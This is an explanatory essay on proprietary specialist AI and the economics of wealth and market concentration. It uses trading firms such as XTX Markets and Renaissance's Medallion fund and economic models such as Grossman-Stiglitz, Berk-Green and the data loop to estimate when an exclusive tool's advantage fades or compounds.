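# Proprietary superhuman specialist AI and the concentration of wealth and power

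## What proprietary specialist AI is and how concentration is measured

Some AI systems do one kind of work better than any human expert, and their owners keep them to themselves. The price-forecasting models of XTX Markets, a London trading firm, are a likely example. The firm says it has 300 employees and a research cluster of more than 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most modern AI. Its models forecast the prices of over 53,000 financial instruments, and it uses the forecasts to trade about $250 billion a day. Its three main UK companies made a combined profit of £1.71 billion in 2025 (Chmiel, 2026, *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*).

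A proprietary specialist is an AI system that beats the best human experts at one kind of task and that only its owner, or those the owner chooses, can use. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but isn't proprietary. Anyone can download it, so it gives no one an advantage over anyone else. General AI, unlike a specialist, can do most kinds of intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same distinction when it excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, from superintelligence because each is superhuman in a single domain.

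Two terms from economics help describe what an owner gains. Excess return is profit above what the same money would earn in an investment of equal risk. Rent is income that lasts only because rivals cannot get the same tool, data or permission. Suppose a firm puts £1 billion into trading and makes £150 million in a year, when an ordinary investment of equal risk would have made £80 million. Its excess return is £70 million. Then suppose every rival acquires an equally good model, and the firm's excess return falls to £10 million, which comes from its long-standing clients. The £60 million it lost was rent. Company accounts show profit, but outsiders have to estimate the risk and capital behind it to work out the excess return. Rent is harder to estimate because it depends on what the firm would earn if rivals had the same tool, which nobody can observe.

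### What "superhuman" has to mean

Testing a claim that a system is superhuman requires a defined task, a measurable result, and a comparison with the right people. Researchers can check a predicted protein structure against one determined in a laboratory, and a price forecast against the actual price a second or a day later, but they have no such measure for whether a system is "better at strategy".

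Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale that compares AI systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of that group, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They put AlphaFold in the top class because, they said, it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists, and they put AlphaGo one class lower. They work at Google DeepMind, which built both systems. They also discussed which tools the humans in the comparison may use, arguing that a driver without any modern safety aids is not the most informative comparison for judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough. Similarly, a financial forecasting model should be compared with a good trader who has ordinary statistical software.

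Even published comparisons often fall short of this. In *Position*, a separate paper on human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 comparisons between people and foundation models, the large models that underlie chatbots. They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims about who performs better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also finds that existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance. Both works concern general models, and a narrow task with a clear score is easier to test. But for specialists as much as for general models, the party making the claim usually picks the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this party can widen or narrow the set of tasks afterwards, though it adds that this is no evidence that the result is false.

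Secrecy often makes the test impossible. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a closed system called IsoDDE, whose predictions include how tightly a candidate drug will bind to a protein. The company released a 27-page report of results but not its method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called IsoDDE a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details." *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, by the blogger amorehead, points out that outside researchers cannot verify the claims while they have no way to run the model.

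Trading is even more opaque, because outsiders do not even get reports of test results. A firm can run its model on past prices to see how much it would have made, but XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026), a set of slides, warns that even apparently strong results can come from fitting noise. Live trading is the real test, but the public sees only annual profit, which depends on speed, capital and client relationships as well as forecasting skill.

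For most closed systems, the claim that they are "superhuman" rests on the owner's own tests or on an inference from profits. The economics do not depend heavily on this claim, because a firm earns money by being better than its rivals, whether or not its system is also better than every living person.

### Wealth, market power and power over everyone else

Discussions of AI and concentration often conflate wealth, market power, and power over people who are not customers, such as the voters in an election or the residents of a country whose laws a company helped to write. Market power is the ability to set terms for buyers and rivals, for instance by raising a price without losing customers or by refusing to supply a competitor.

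Wealth and power do not always go together. A trading firm that makes a fraction of a penny on each of a billion trades may become very rich while everyone it trades with remains free to trade elsewhere. A small business that is the only supplier of a program every chipmaker needs could dictate terms to companies a hundred times its size. A newspaper owner can lose money every year and still sway an election.

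They can also reinforce one another. XTX Markets told the Canadian Foreign Exchange Committee (2026) on 2 March that the computing power needed for its methods is "a massive barrier to entry", and that only a very small number of firms might end up able to compete on the main trading venues. A firm that already owns the computers has some reason to want its rivals to believe this. If XTX is right, though, wealth would turn into market power on those venues, because profits pay for the chips that keep others out. Conversion is the further step in which an owner turns profit from one field into influence outside it, such as political influence or a stake in general AI.

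Wealth shows up in accounts, at least roughly. Power over outsiders has no agreed unit. For market power, economists usually begin with concentration: how much of a market's sales a few firms hold. The simpler of the two usual measures adds up the percentage shares of the largest firms, often the largest four. The Herfindahl index (in full the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI) squares every firm's percentage share and adds the squares:

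HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with many tiny firms scores near zero. Five small markets show how the two measures differ.

| Market shares (%) | Largest firm (%) | Largest four (%) | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 30 | 100 | 2,600 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 100 | 5,200 |
| 30, 15, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 | 30 | 75 | 1,800 |
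| 30, 25, 15, 15, 10, 5 | 30 | 85 | 2,100 |

The four-firm share is 100% in each of the top three rows, although in one of those markets a single company sells more than twice as much as the others combined. The Herfindahl index reflects this difference because it squares each firm's share, which gives big firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure. That number is four in the top row and slightly under two in the market with the 70% firm.

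The example of a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's reference page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. According to the same page, US agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. The last two rows come from ProMarket (2024), a publication on competition policy, and show a market before and after firms with shares of 15% and 10% merge. The merger raises the index by 300 points, to 2,100. This would trigger a presumption of illegality under the current US guidelines, which date from 2023, but not under the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Although the index is an exact calculation, that threshold is a policy choice. The 2023 guidelines continue to shape merger review, according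 to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

Both measures need a market with boundaries and sales, so they are poorly suited to closed specialist models. A drug company that uses its own model in-house sells no model, so the model has no market share. Its effect appears years later, if at all, in the sales of a medicine. A trading firm may handle a modest share of the turnover in each of thousands of instruments, in markets with low Herfindahl figures, and still take a much larger share of the profit. Low concentration is therefore weak evidence that an exclusive tool earns little, and high concentration is weak evidence that AI is responsible, since many markets had only a few suppliers long before they used machine learning.

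### The proposal to build tools instead of general AI

Exclusive tools would concern competition economists in any case, but they also matter to AI policy because some writers want the world to build narrow tools instead of general AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sets out a detailed version of this proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He argues that the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence, because they could replace people wholesale and escape their control, and that a system lacking at least one of the three is probably manageable. He calls the controllable kind "Tool AI", a category that covers general models that only answer questions and assemblies of narrow parts that humans can supervise, as well as specialists.

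His main proposal is to cap computation at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Few specialist systems would come near these limits. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind OpenAI's GPT-4, which he puts at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. AlphaFold therefore used about one five-millionth of what his training cap would allow. He would also impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on developers of systems that combine all three properties, with exemptions for narrow, weak or passive systems.

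He then proposes safety rules that get stricter as a system becomes strong in more of these properties. A system strong in only one would face no requirements before training. His examples of strong autonomy include financial trading bots, so a bot that also trades at expert level would count as strong in two. Its developer would have to register it and, before putting it to use, would need independent audits and an approved case that it will not cause major harm. The rules all concern safety, and none of them limits how much an owner may earn from a tool or requires the owner to share it.

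Aguirre argues that humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at AI tools. He writes that physics does not need an artificial physicist because it has human ones, and that human physicists, biologists and chemists will do the rest if they have powerful tools. He assumes that these scientists will have access to the tools, but only the owner and its chosen partners have access to a closed system like IsoDDE.

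He discusses ownership in a section on the concentration of power. He doubts that releasing models openly would solve the problem, partly because users can strip out the safeguards and because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. He prefers new kinds of owner: governments under democratic oversight, nonprofits like Mozilla (maker of the Firefox browser), or structures that spread ownership very widely. AI companies would pay the people whose data they train on. Governments could put part of their tax revenue from AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund that holds shares in those companies and pays dividends to the public. AI assistants would owe their users a legal duty of loyalty, as a trustee does.

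Most of these proposals fit companies that sell general-purpose models to the public. A trading firm has no assistant that could owe users a duty of loyalty, and it trains its models mainly on market prices, which have no author to pay. A public fund could hold shares in such a firm, but Aguirre concedes that only some governments will be able to set one up. He also writes that none of the ways of spreading power will emerge by default. If he is right, giving up general AI and doing nothing more would leave the best tools with whoever built them. How their power would compare with the power that general AI might confer is a separate dispute.

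### Four questions for every case

Such ownership will matter more in some fields than in others, but the same four questions apply to a trading model, a drug-design system and a chip-design program.

The excess return after the cost of chips, data and staff measures how much the advantage earns. It depends heavily on the tool's capacity limit, the amount of money or work beyond which its extra gains fall to nothing. A trading model that doubles £1 million in a year may earn no excess return on £10 billion, because orders of that size move the prices it exploits.

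One useful measure of how long a proprietary system's advantage lasts is the imitation lag, the time between a closed system's first demonstration and the first openly available system of about equal performance. The same lag can be worth very different amounts to different companies. A trading firm profits from its lead daily, but only until rivals catch up. A drug company may need the better model only once, to find the right molecule, after which a patent protects the income even if every university has an equally good model a year later.

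A specialist AI owner's power can extend beyond the AI's field through conversion. It can also extend through denial of access, in which the owner gains leverage by withholding a tool or dataset that others need. This works only if other people depend on the tool, so the owner of a trading model that nobody else has used gains little by withholding it.

The owner of a specialist AI can lose its advantage if rivals copy the method or hire the people who know it, if a university group releases something as good for free, or if a regulator forces access. Sometimes the advantage fades on its own. XTX Markets describes the real edge in financial markets, if it exists at all, as "usually tiny and fleeting", and expects diminishing returns from larger models and more data to reduce margins further. An owner can also choose to give up the advantage, as Google DeepMind did when it made AlphaFold's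 predictions of protein structure available to other researchers.

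## What economic theory predicts about exclusive tools

Economic theory gives some reasons to expect an exclusive tool's advantage to fade and others to expect it to grow. Which reasons prevail depends on the field, such as how far a purchase moves the price or how quickly data go out of date. Most of the relevant models describe investors, or firms that collect data from their customers. The models assume only that some people can predict better than others, whether or not they use machine learning.

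### Why better information still earns something

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that market prices cannot reflect everything anyone could find out when information costs money. Many financial economists in the 1970s believed that prices roughly did, which would mean that a better forecasting model earns nothing. But if prices revealed everything, a trader could stop paying for research, infer the same information from prices and do just as well. Every trader would then stop, prices would have nothing to reveal, and research would become profitable again.

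In their model, investors choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's payoff has a part that anyone can learn by paying a fee c, and a part that nobody can learn. Investors who don't pay can still watch the price, which tends to rise when informed investors have good news. But the price also moves because the asset's supply varies at random, and the uninformed can't tell the two causes apart. This noise lets the informed profit from what they know.

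As more investors pay for the information, their trading makes the price more revealing, and each of them has fewer uninformed people to profit from. Investors keep switching sides until both groups are equally well off, counting the fee. The share of the learnable news (strictly, of its variance) that the price still hides is then

hidden share = (e^(2Ac) − 1) / n

Here A measures how much investors dislike risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part of the payoff divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If Ac is 0.05 and the two parts have equal variance (n = 1), the price fails to reveal about 11% of the learnable news. If better research raises n to 4, that share falls below 3%. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because extra noise makes information more profitable, so more investors buy it until the price is as revealing as before.

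Grossman and Stiglitz also found that as the information approaches perfection, the fraction of investors who buy it falls towards zero. A few informed traders bet so heavily on what they know that the price reveals it to everyone else. A near-perfect forecasting model might therefore be worth buying for only a few users. XTX Markets also expects few competitors, but because of the cost of the computers.

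Anyone in the model can buy the information for the same fee, so the gain from trading on it just covers the fee, which doesn't explain large fortunes. With an exclusive tool, the cost is no longer the same for everyone. Suppose one firm spends £20 million a year on forecasts that would cost any rival £100 million. Rivals will stay out as long as the forecasts would earn them less than £100 million, so the firm can keep up to £80 million a year, all of it economic rent. The model also assumes that no trader is big enough to move the price alone. A firm that is big enough has a reason to limit its trading, because others can infer what it knows from its orders.

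### The capacity limit

How much one owner can collect depends on what happens as it invests more money. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models this for mutual funds, which pool and invest savers' money. A skilled manager finds underpriced shares, but buying them pushes up the price, and a bigger fund has to buy more of them. Berk and Green assume that such costs rise faster than the fund grows.

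In the simplest case the costs rise with the square of the capital. Let K be the capital, a the excess return on the first dollar, and b a number that sets how quickly costs mount. The yearly profit above the market return is

profit = aK − bK²

One more dollar of capital adds a − 2bK to this. The owner should keep adding capital until that amount reaches zero, which gives

best K = a/2b

Putting this back into the first line gives a²/2b − a²/4b, so the most the owner can earn in a year is

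highest profit = a²/4b

If a tool earns 60% on the first dollar (a = 0.6) and b is 0.03 per billion dollars, profit is highest at 0.6/0.06, or $10 billion, of capital. That profit is 0.36/0.12, or $3 billion a year.

| Capital ($ billion) | Gain before costs ($ billion) | Costs of size ($ billion) | Profit ($ billion) | Profit as % of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 57 |
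| 5 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 45 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 30 |
| 15 | 9.00 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 15 |
| 20 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

At $10 billion the tool still earns 30% on average, but the next dollar earns nothing extra. If profits could be reinvested at 30%, $10 billion would grow to about $138 billion in ten years. Under the capacity limit, the tool earns $30 billion in excess profit over the same period, and the owner does best to pay it out, as Renaissance Technologies does with its Medallion fund.

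An owner can raise the limit on profit. Doubling a, the return on the first dollar, quadruples the maximum profit. Using an equally good model in each of five separate markets multiplies the maximum by five, provided that trades in one market don't move prices in the others. XTX Markets, which trades tens of thousands of instruments, seems to have expanded in this way. A trading firm's profits can therefore grow for years even though the profit from each of its strategies is limited.

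Berk and Green's model also explains why the gains may not show up in investors' returns. Savers keep adding money to a good fund until they expect no more from it than from the market as a whole. If the manager in the example charged a yearly fee of 1.5%, savers would supply $200 billion. The manager would use $10 billion for the clever strategy, put the other $190 billion into an ordinary market index, and collect $3 billion a year in fees. The savers would get the market return, and someone who looked only at their returns would conclude that the manager had no skill. Berk and Green estimate that about 80% of US fund managers could beat their own fees on the first dollar they invest. The estimate is rough because they chose two key settings by eye to match how often funds close and how money flows between them.

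Critics have challenged both the model and its central assumption, that size hurts returns. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles what happens when investment gains or losses push a fund away from its best size. An early version of *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, which Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) later published, tested the assumption by comparing funds with almost identical records on either side of a threshold in the star ratings of the research firm Morningstar. The higher-rated funds attracted much more money, but the estimates gave little evidence that the extra money lowered returns.

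This is a problem for the theory of mutual funds, but perhaps a smaller one for trading models. Many mutual funds hold widely traded shares for months and can buy them gradually. A model that profits from a price error lasting a few seconds has to trade before the error disappears, so b is probably much larger.

Outside finance, the capacity limit has other causes. A drug company may run out of promising proteins to target, or chemists to make the molecules its model generates. The algebra still applies if each further project is worth less than the one before, though the decline is unlikely to follow an exact square law.

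### The data loop

On the other hand, a tool can improve with use. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) describes firms that must guess the best way to make and sell their goods while conditions keep changing. Each sale generates data that improve the next guess. Better guesses raise quality, which makes it worthwhile to produce more, and the extra sales generate more data.

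The same loop works against a young firm. With little data it makes low-quality goods, so it sells little and gathers little new data. It may have to sell at a loss for years to gather enough, and Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable. For many settings of the model, a firm grows slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Few firms stay medium-sized for long. A late entrant has a harder time than the pioneers did, because established, data-rich firms have already pushed down the price of high-quality goods.

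The loop weakens as data accumulate. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's knowledge by the precision of its forecasts, which is one divided by the average squared error. Raising precision from 1 to 2 halves that error, while raising it from 10 to 11 cuts an already small error by only 9%. Squared error cannot fall below zero, and some events remain unpredictable however much data a firm has.

Old data also lose value as conditions change, and the firms with the most knowledge lose the most. In the model, the share of knowledge that a firm loses each period is

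loss = 1 − 1/(ρ² + vΩ)

where Ω is the precision of its forecasts, ρ measures how strongly present conditions carry over into the next period, and v is the variance of new changes. Set ρ to 1 and v to 0.1. A firm with a precision of 1 loses about 9% of its knowledge each period, and a firm with a precision of 10 loses half. The leader has ten times the knowledge but needs 55 times as much new data to stand still. Farboodi and Veldkamp expect data about customers' tastes to keep their value much longer than data about the flow of orders for shares.

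They make one important exception, for firms that use their data for research. If each discovery permanently raises the quality from which the next one starts, growth need not level off. For example, a firm that uses data to invent a better material keeps the invention, whereas a firm that uses data to set prices has to work them out again each week.

Measurements of machine learning suggest that the returns to data diminish slowly. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a curve to several image-recognition studies and found that doubling the number of training images cut the error rate by roughly 6% on average. In experiments at Google, the improvement showed no sign of flattening at 300 million images. On Jones and Tonetti's curve, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data would make about 21% more errors, which is a clear handicap but one that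 a firm can survive in many businesses.

### Who gains when prediction improves

The loop can also work through tools that outsiders own. *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2018) starts from the fact that a large, old company has produced more data than a small, new one. As investors' computers improve, investors become surer about the large company and accept a lower return for holding its shares, so it can raise money cheaply and grow. The company benefits even if it owns no special tool.

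The simulations followed two firms, one five times the size of the other, as investors' computing power grew in line with real processor speeds. In the simulation starting in 1980, the large firm grew by an average of 39.5% a year over the first five years and the small one by 7.3%. Starting in 2000, with far more computing power available, the figures were 59.9% and 7.3%. When computing power was frozen at its 1985 level, the large firm's growth steadily slowed and the two converged in size. Even when computing power kept growing, the small firm eventually built up enough of a record to catch up.

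These numbers show what the mechanism could do at full strength. Begenau and colleagues say they chose the data-availability settings to give the mechanism a chance of mattering. Among real US listed companies, large firms' sales grew 1.4 percentage points a year faster than small firms' before 1980, and 2.4 points faster from 1980 to 2007. The gap widened as the model predicts, but it is far smaller than the simulated gap, and many other things changed over those years.

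A small firm's ability to enter a market may depend as much on finance as on data. Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, find that data generally favor large firms, but that a small firm that uses data well can overtake older ones if someone funds its early losses.

*Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) applies similar reasoning to investment income. In its model, information technology improves for all investors, but the more sophisticated ones gain more from it. The less sophisticated now face better-informed opponents, so they move from risky assets into safer ones that pay less. Overall returns fall and trading volume rises, yet capital income becomes more unequal.

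The result holds only if some investors start ahead. In a 2015 version, Kacperczyk and colleagues report that the model reproduces the growth of this inequality in US data. That match does not rule out other causes, such as rising share prices that favored people who already owned shares. But the model does show that an owner can earn less on each dollar and still get further ahead of everyone else, so falling returns do not prove that concentration is falling.

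### Why owners keep shareable things to themselves

Economists call data nonrival because one firm can use a dataset without leaving less of it for others, which isn't true of a building or a truck. If every hospital could train a skin-cancer detector on every other hospital's images, all the detectors would improve. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, explain why firms may hoard data anyway. Selling data brings in money but also helps competitors, one of which may then drive the seller out of business. That would be a disaster for the seller, but for society it is often just a change of owner, so firms sell less data than would be best overall.

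In the main numerical example of the 2019 working paper, firms would ideally share 56% of their data with others, after allowing for customers' dislike of losing privacy. Firms that own the data sell only 13%, and the resulting loss to people is equivalent to a permanent 7.5% cut in consumption. If customers own their data instead, they sell 49%, and the loss shrinks to about half a percent. Jones and Tonetti offer this as an illustration, not an estimate for the US economy. The example assumes that selling all its data would raise a firm's yearly risk of displacement by 20 percentage points. If that added risk is small enough, firms sell as much data as is best for society, or more.

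They also point out that firms in such an economy would like to merge into one giant company. Like hoarding, a merger would keep the data from helping competitors, but the merged company could use all of it.

A trained model is as easy to copy as a dataset, so the argument should cover exclusive tools as well. A trading firm has a further reason for secrecy. Its software is nonrival, but the profit opportunities are not. Take the tool with a capacity limit of $10 billion and suppose that a rival obtains an identical copy. If both trade in the same market and each chooses its own best amount of capital, each will invest about $6.7 billion and earn $1.33 billion. The original owner has lost more than half of its $3 billion. With N identical users, each earns

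a² / (b(N + 1)²)

With ten users, that comes to about $100 million each, or $1 billion in total. The remaining $2 billion goes to the people they trade with, who now get better prices. A drug company that shared its model would see a smaller effect, since two companies can use the same model on different diseases.

### Bottlenecks

A tool can be far better than any human and still change little, if it does only part of the job. Suppose it speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k. If the whole job took one unit of time before, it now takes

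time = (1 − s) + s/k

The work a tool doesn't handle limits how much it can speed up the whole job, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If the tool handles a third of the work, doubling the speed of that third cuts the total time by 17%, and making it ten times faster cuts the total by 30%. Even a tool that finishes its third instantly saves only a third of the time, so a twelve-year project still takes eight years. To make the whole job ten times faster, a tool has to cover at least 90% of it.

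The formula assumes that the stages happen in sequence and that the tool doesn't affect the other stages. The second assumption is often false. A model that picks better drug candidates may prevent failures in clinical trials years later, even though it isn't used in the trials. In that case, s is larger than it appears. An engineer might also use a faster simulator to try a hundred designs in the time one used to take, which improves the product without shortening the schedule.

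Bottlenecks also affect who profits. Once a tool makes design nearly instant, the scarce resource is whatever remains slow, such as factory production, laboratory testing or a regulator's approval. If one company controls production, it can raise its price and take much of what the tool saves. The tool's owner does best when it also owns the slow step or when many suppliers compete to provide it.

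### Contests in which a tiny lead takes everything

Some contests have a single prize, unlike most markets, where a slightly better product wins slightly more customers. One such contest is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an outdated price by reacting to public information faster than others. When a price jumps in Chicago, the first order to reach New York can trade at the old price, and an order that arrives a microsecond later gets nothing. Drug patents work similarly, since the runner-up may lose the right to sell the same molecule.

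The value of a lead in such a contest depends on how much luck is involved. Suppose two firms' reaction times are normally distributed, and one firm is faster on average by a tenth of the standard deviation. It will win about 53% of the races. If better equipment cuts the random variation to a tenth of what it was and the average lead stays the same, the faster firm will win 76%. After another tenfold cut, it will win practically every time. The rival that made 21% more errors for lack of data might do well enough in an ordinary market but win almost nothing in this kind of contest.

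A large prize does not guarantee a large excess return. Two equally matched firms competing for £100 million a year may together spend nearly that much on faster equipment and better models. The winner makes a large profit only if it can stay ahead for less than its rivals would have to spend, which again requires something they can't buy.

Society does not necessarily gain from the effort either. In one version of Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, one firm's skill at attracting customers reduces what the others can earn. In the extreme case, the firms' gains from data cancel out. Each firm still has an incentive to collect more data, and the economy spends too much on both data and equipment.

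### Where returns should fade and where they should compound

Diminishing returns should be clearest in trading. As a firm's capital grows, its percentage return should fall, and it should pay out profits that it can't reinvest at the old rate. A firm that reinvested most of its profit in the same markets for a decade and kept earning the same percentage would refute this prediction. Rising profits alone would not, because better models and new markets both let a firm profitably invest more.

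Where firms compete by learning from customer data, the leader should pull ahead early and then improve more slowly. The gap should close sooner if the data go out of date quickly or if newcomers can find investors. It would count against the theory if the firms with the most data were still pulling further ahead in an established field where even their smaller rivals have plenty.

If firms hoard data because they fear being displaced, opening a dataset should bring in new firms and new discoveries, at some loss to the former owner. If little happens, some other input was probably scarcer than the data. In drug and chip design, total development time should fall by a much smaller percentage than the time spent on the stage that uses the tool. A bigger fall would mean the tool also improves the stages around it.

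Compounding is most likely when a tool helps to build its own successor or makes discoveries that its owner can keep using. The imitation lag should then lengthen with each generation. If open systems keep catching up just as quickly, compounding is weaker than the owner might hope. In single-prize contests, by contrast, one firm could take most of the money even if the imitation lag is short and its rivals score almost as well on every test.

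The capacity limit also matters outside the tool's own field, because an owner that has reached it receives large profits every year and has no equally good use for them within that field. If conversion is common among owners of exclusive tools, those that have reached the limit are the most likely to attempt it.

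## What trading firms' accounts show

The longest published record of an exclusive trading tool belongs to the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. Medallion trades by algorithm and holds thousands of positions at a time, some very briefly and others for a week or two. Renaissance publishes no results, but the journalist Gregory Zuckerman published the fund's yearly returns in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, his 2019 book on Simons. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, analyzed them in a paper the same year.

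*Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, LeCompte's summary of Cornell's paper, reports that Medallion returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after fees from 1988 to 2018. Before fees, it never had a losing year, and its lowest annual return after the first two years was 31.5%. A rising stock market doesn't explain these returns. Cornell found that Medallion's return tended to be about one percentage point lower for every point the market rose, and it made 74.6% during the financial crisis.

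Cornell also compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who knew every month whether shares would beat Treasury bills (short-term US government debt) and always held the better of the two. That investor would have turned $100 into $331,288. On paper, Medallion would have turned it into $399 million. Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, reported that Cornell found no convincing explanation for Medallion's returns.

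The Medallion fund's edge on each trade seems to be tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. Suppose that every trade independently wins or loses $1,000. After 100 trades, the expected gain is $1,500, but luck typically moves the result by $10,000 in either direction. After a million trades, the expected gain is $15 million, and luck typically moves the result by only $1 million. No human trader could place that many orders, so a model like this can beat people even if its forecasts on individual trades are no more accurate than a good trader's.

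### What Medallion's cap prevents

Medallion stopped taking outside money in 1993. According to Rekenthaler (2017), in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, Renaissance cashed out the remaining outside investors in 2006, and since then only its employees have been able to invest. They pay a yearly fee of 5% of their investment plus 44% of the remaining profit. Since the fees go to the firm they work for, the return before fees is a better measure of what they earn as a group.

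The fund also pays out nearly all its profit, which is how an owner should behave once it reaches a capacity limit. Whyte notes that the fund earned more than 29% after fees every year from 2010 to 2018, yet its size stayed at about $10 billion. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University who commented on Cornell's paper, credits much of the fund's long success to this discipline.

Without the limit, a fund that started with $1 billion and compounded at 39% a year for 30 years would end with about $19.5 trillion, roughly what the US economy produced in 2017. A $10 billion fund that earns 66% a year and pays out its profits makes $6.6 billion annually. Even if Medallion had been that large for all 30 years, its profits would have totaled $198 billion, about 1% of $19.5 trillion.

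For this reason Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, object to compounding the yearly returns. From the fund's size and trading profits, and assuming a financing rate of 3%, they estimate a compound return of 32.6% a year before fees, about half the 63.3% that Cornell's calculation implies. Payouts can easily cause such a gap. If a fund earns 66% a year on a constant sum and pays out all its profits, an owner who keeps the payouts in cash turns $1 into about $21 over 31 years, a compound rate of 10%. Guo and Liu also used Simons's personal wealth as a proxy and found that it grew by 25.6% a year over the 33 years to 2020, or about 1,800-fold in total.

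Renaissance also runs larger funds for outsiders, which do not follow Medallion's strategy. In 2018 two of them returned 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion returned 76%. The 76% seems to be before fees, which would have reduced it to about 40%, still several times the better of the other two returns. By April 17, 2020, three of the outside funds were down between 7% and 9% for the year, 17 to 19 percentage points behind Medallion, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*. The gap was narrower in 2016, when two outside funds returned 21.5% and 10.7% against Medallion's 25%, according to Rekenthaler.

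His 25% is hard to reconcile with Whyte's statement that Medallion earned more than 29% in each of those years. He also put the fund's size at $3.5 billion, not $10 billion. Outsiders disagree even about basic facts when a firm publishes nothing. But nobody disputes that the firm with the world's best-known trading models has earned fairly ordinary returns when it manages larger sums in other ways.

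Borrowing accounts for part of Medallion's percentage return. In a comment to Whyte, Zuckerman called "ample and cheap leverage" an overlooked key to the results. Leverage means investing borrowed money alongside one's own. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, borrows another $40 billion at 3% and earns 15% on the whole $50 billion. It makes $7.5 billion, pays $1.2 billion in interest and reports a return of 63% on its own capital. A rival that used an identical model but paid 6% interest would report 51%. According to Zuckerman, lenders offer Medallion good terms because its returns are so steady, so its cheap credit depends partly on its model.

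Harvey suspects that Medallion also has very low trading costs, and he thinks secrecy has lasted because people rarely leave. The right to invest in the fund is a strong reason to stay. According to a review of Zuckerman's book by CFA Institute, a professional association for investment analysts, Renaissance fired an employee named David Magerman, he sued, and the firm settled by giving him access to Medallion.

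Whyte's interviewees could not name another quantitative fund that had done as well for as long, although many firms had tried. That suggests an imitation lag of three decades or more, far longer than theory predicts for a trading edge. Harvey nevertheless thought in 2020 that it was "just a matter of time" before others worked out the algorithms. A hedge fund consultant who read Cornell's paper thought Medallion looked unique only because Cornell had compared it with ordinary investment funds. He considered it a technology business that needs some capital but not a lot, and said it should be compared with trading firms.

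### XTX Markets

The trading firm XTX Markets is the clearest case of profit from machine learning because its central business is forecasting prices and its UK companies file public accounts. XTX says it uses its forecasts to trade on exchanges and other venues and to quote prices directly to clients.

Suppose XTX's model predicts that a share will be worth $50.02 in a few seconds, while the exchange shows buyers at $49.99 and sellers at $50.00. XTX can buy at $50.00 and sell after the price rises. It can also offer a client $50.01 for the share, two cents more than buyers on the exchange are offering, and still expect to gain a cent. A firm with a worse forecast would either offer less and lose the client, or offer too much and lose money.

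XTX's gain on each trade is also small. The firm trades $250 billion a day, or about $62 trillion a year. Its 2025 revenue was £3.93 billion, or roughly $5 billion, which is less than a dollar for every $10,000 traded. This comparison is rough because the revenue is for three UK companies, while the trading volume is for the whole group.

The group records almost all its profit in the company that develops its software, according to the accounts Chmiel reports. That company, XTX Markets Technologies, charges the group's two trading companies for using the software. In 2025 it had 127 employees and made £1.69 billion of the £1.71 billion combined profit. The trading companies made about £22 million between them.

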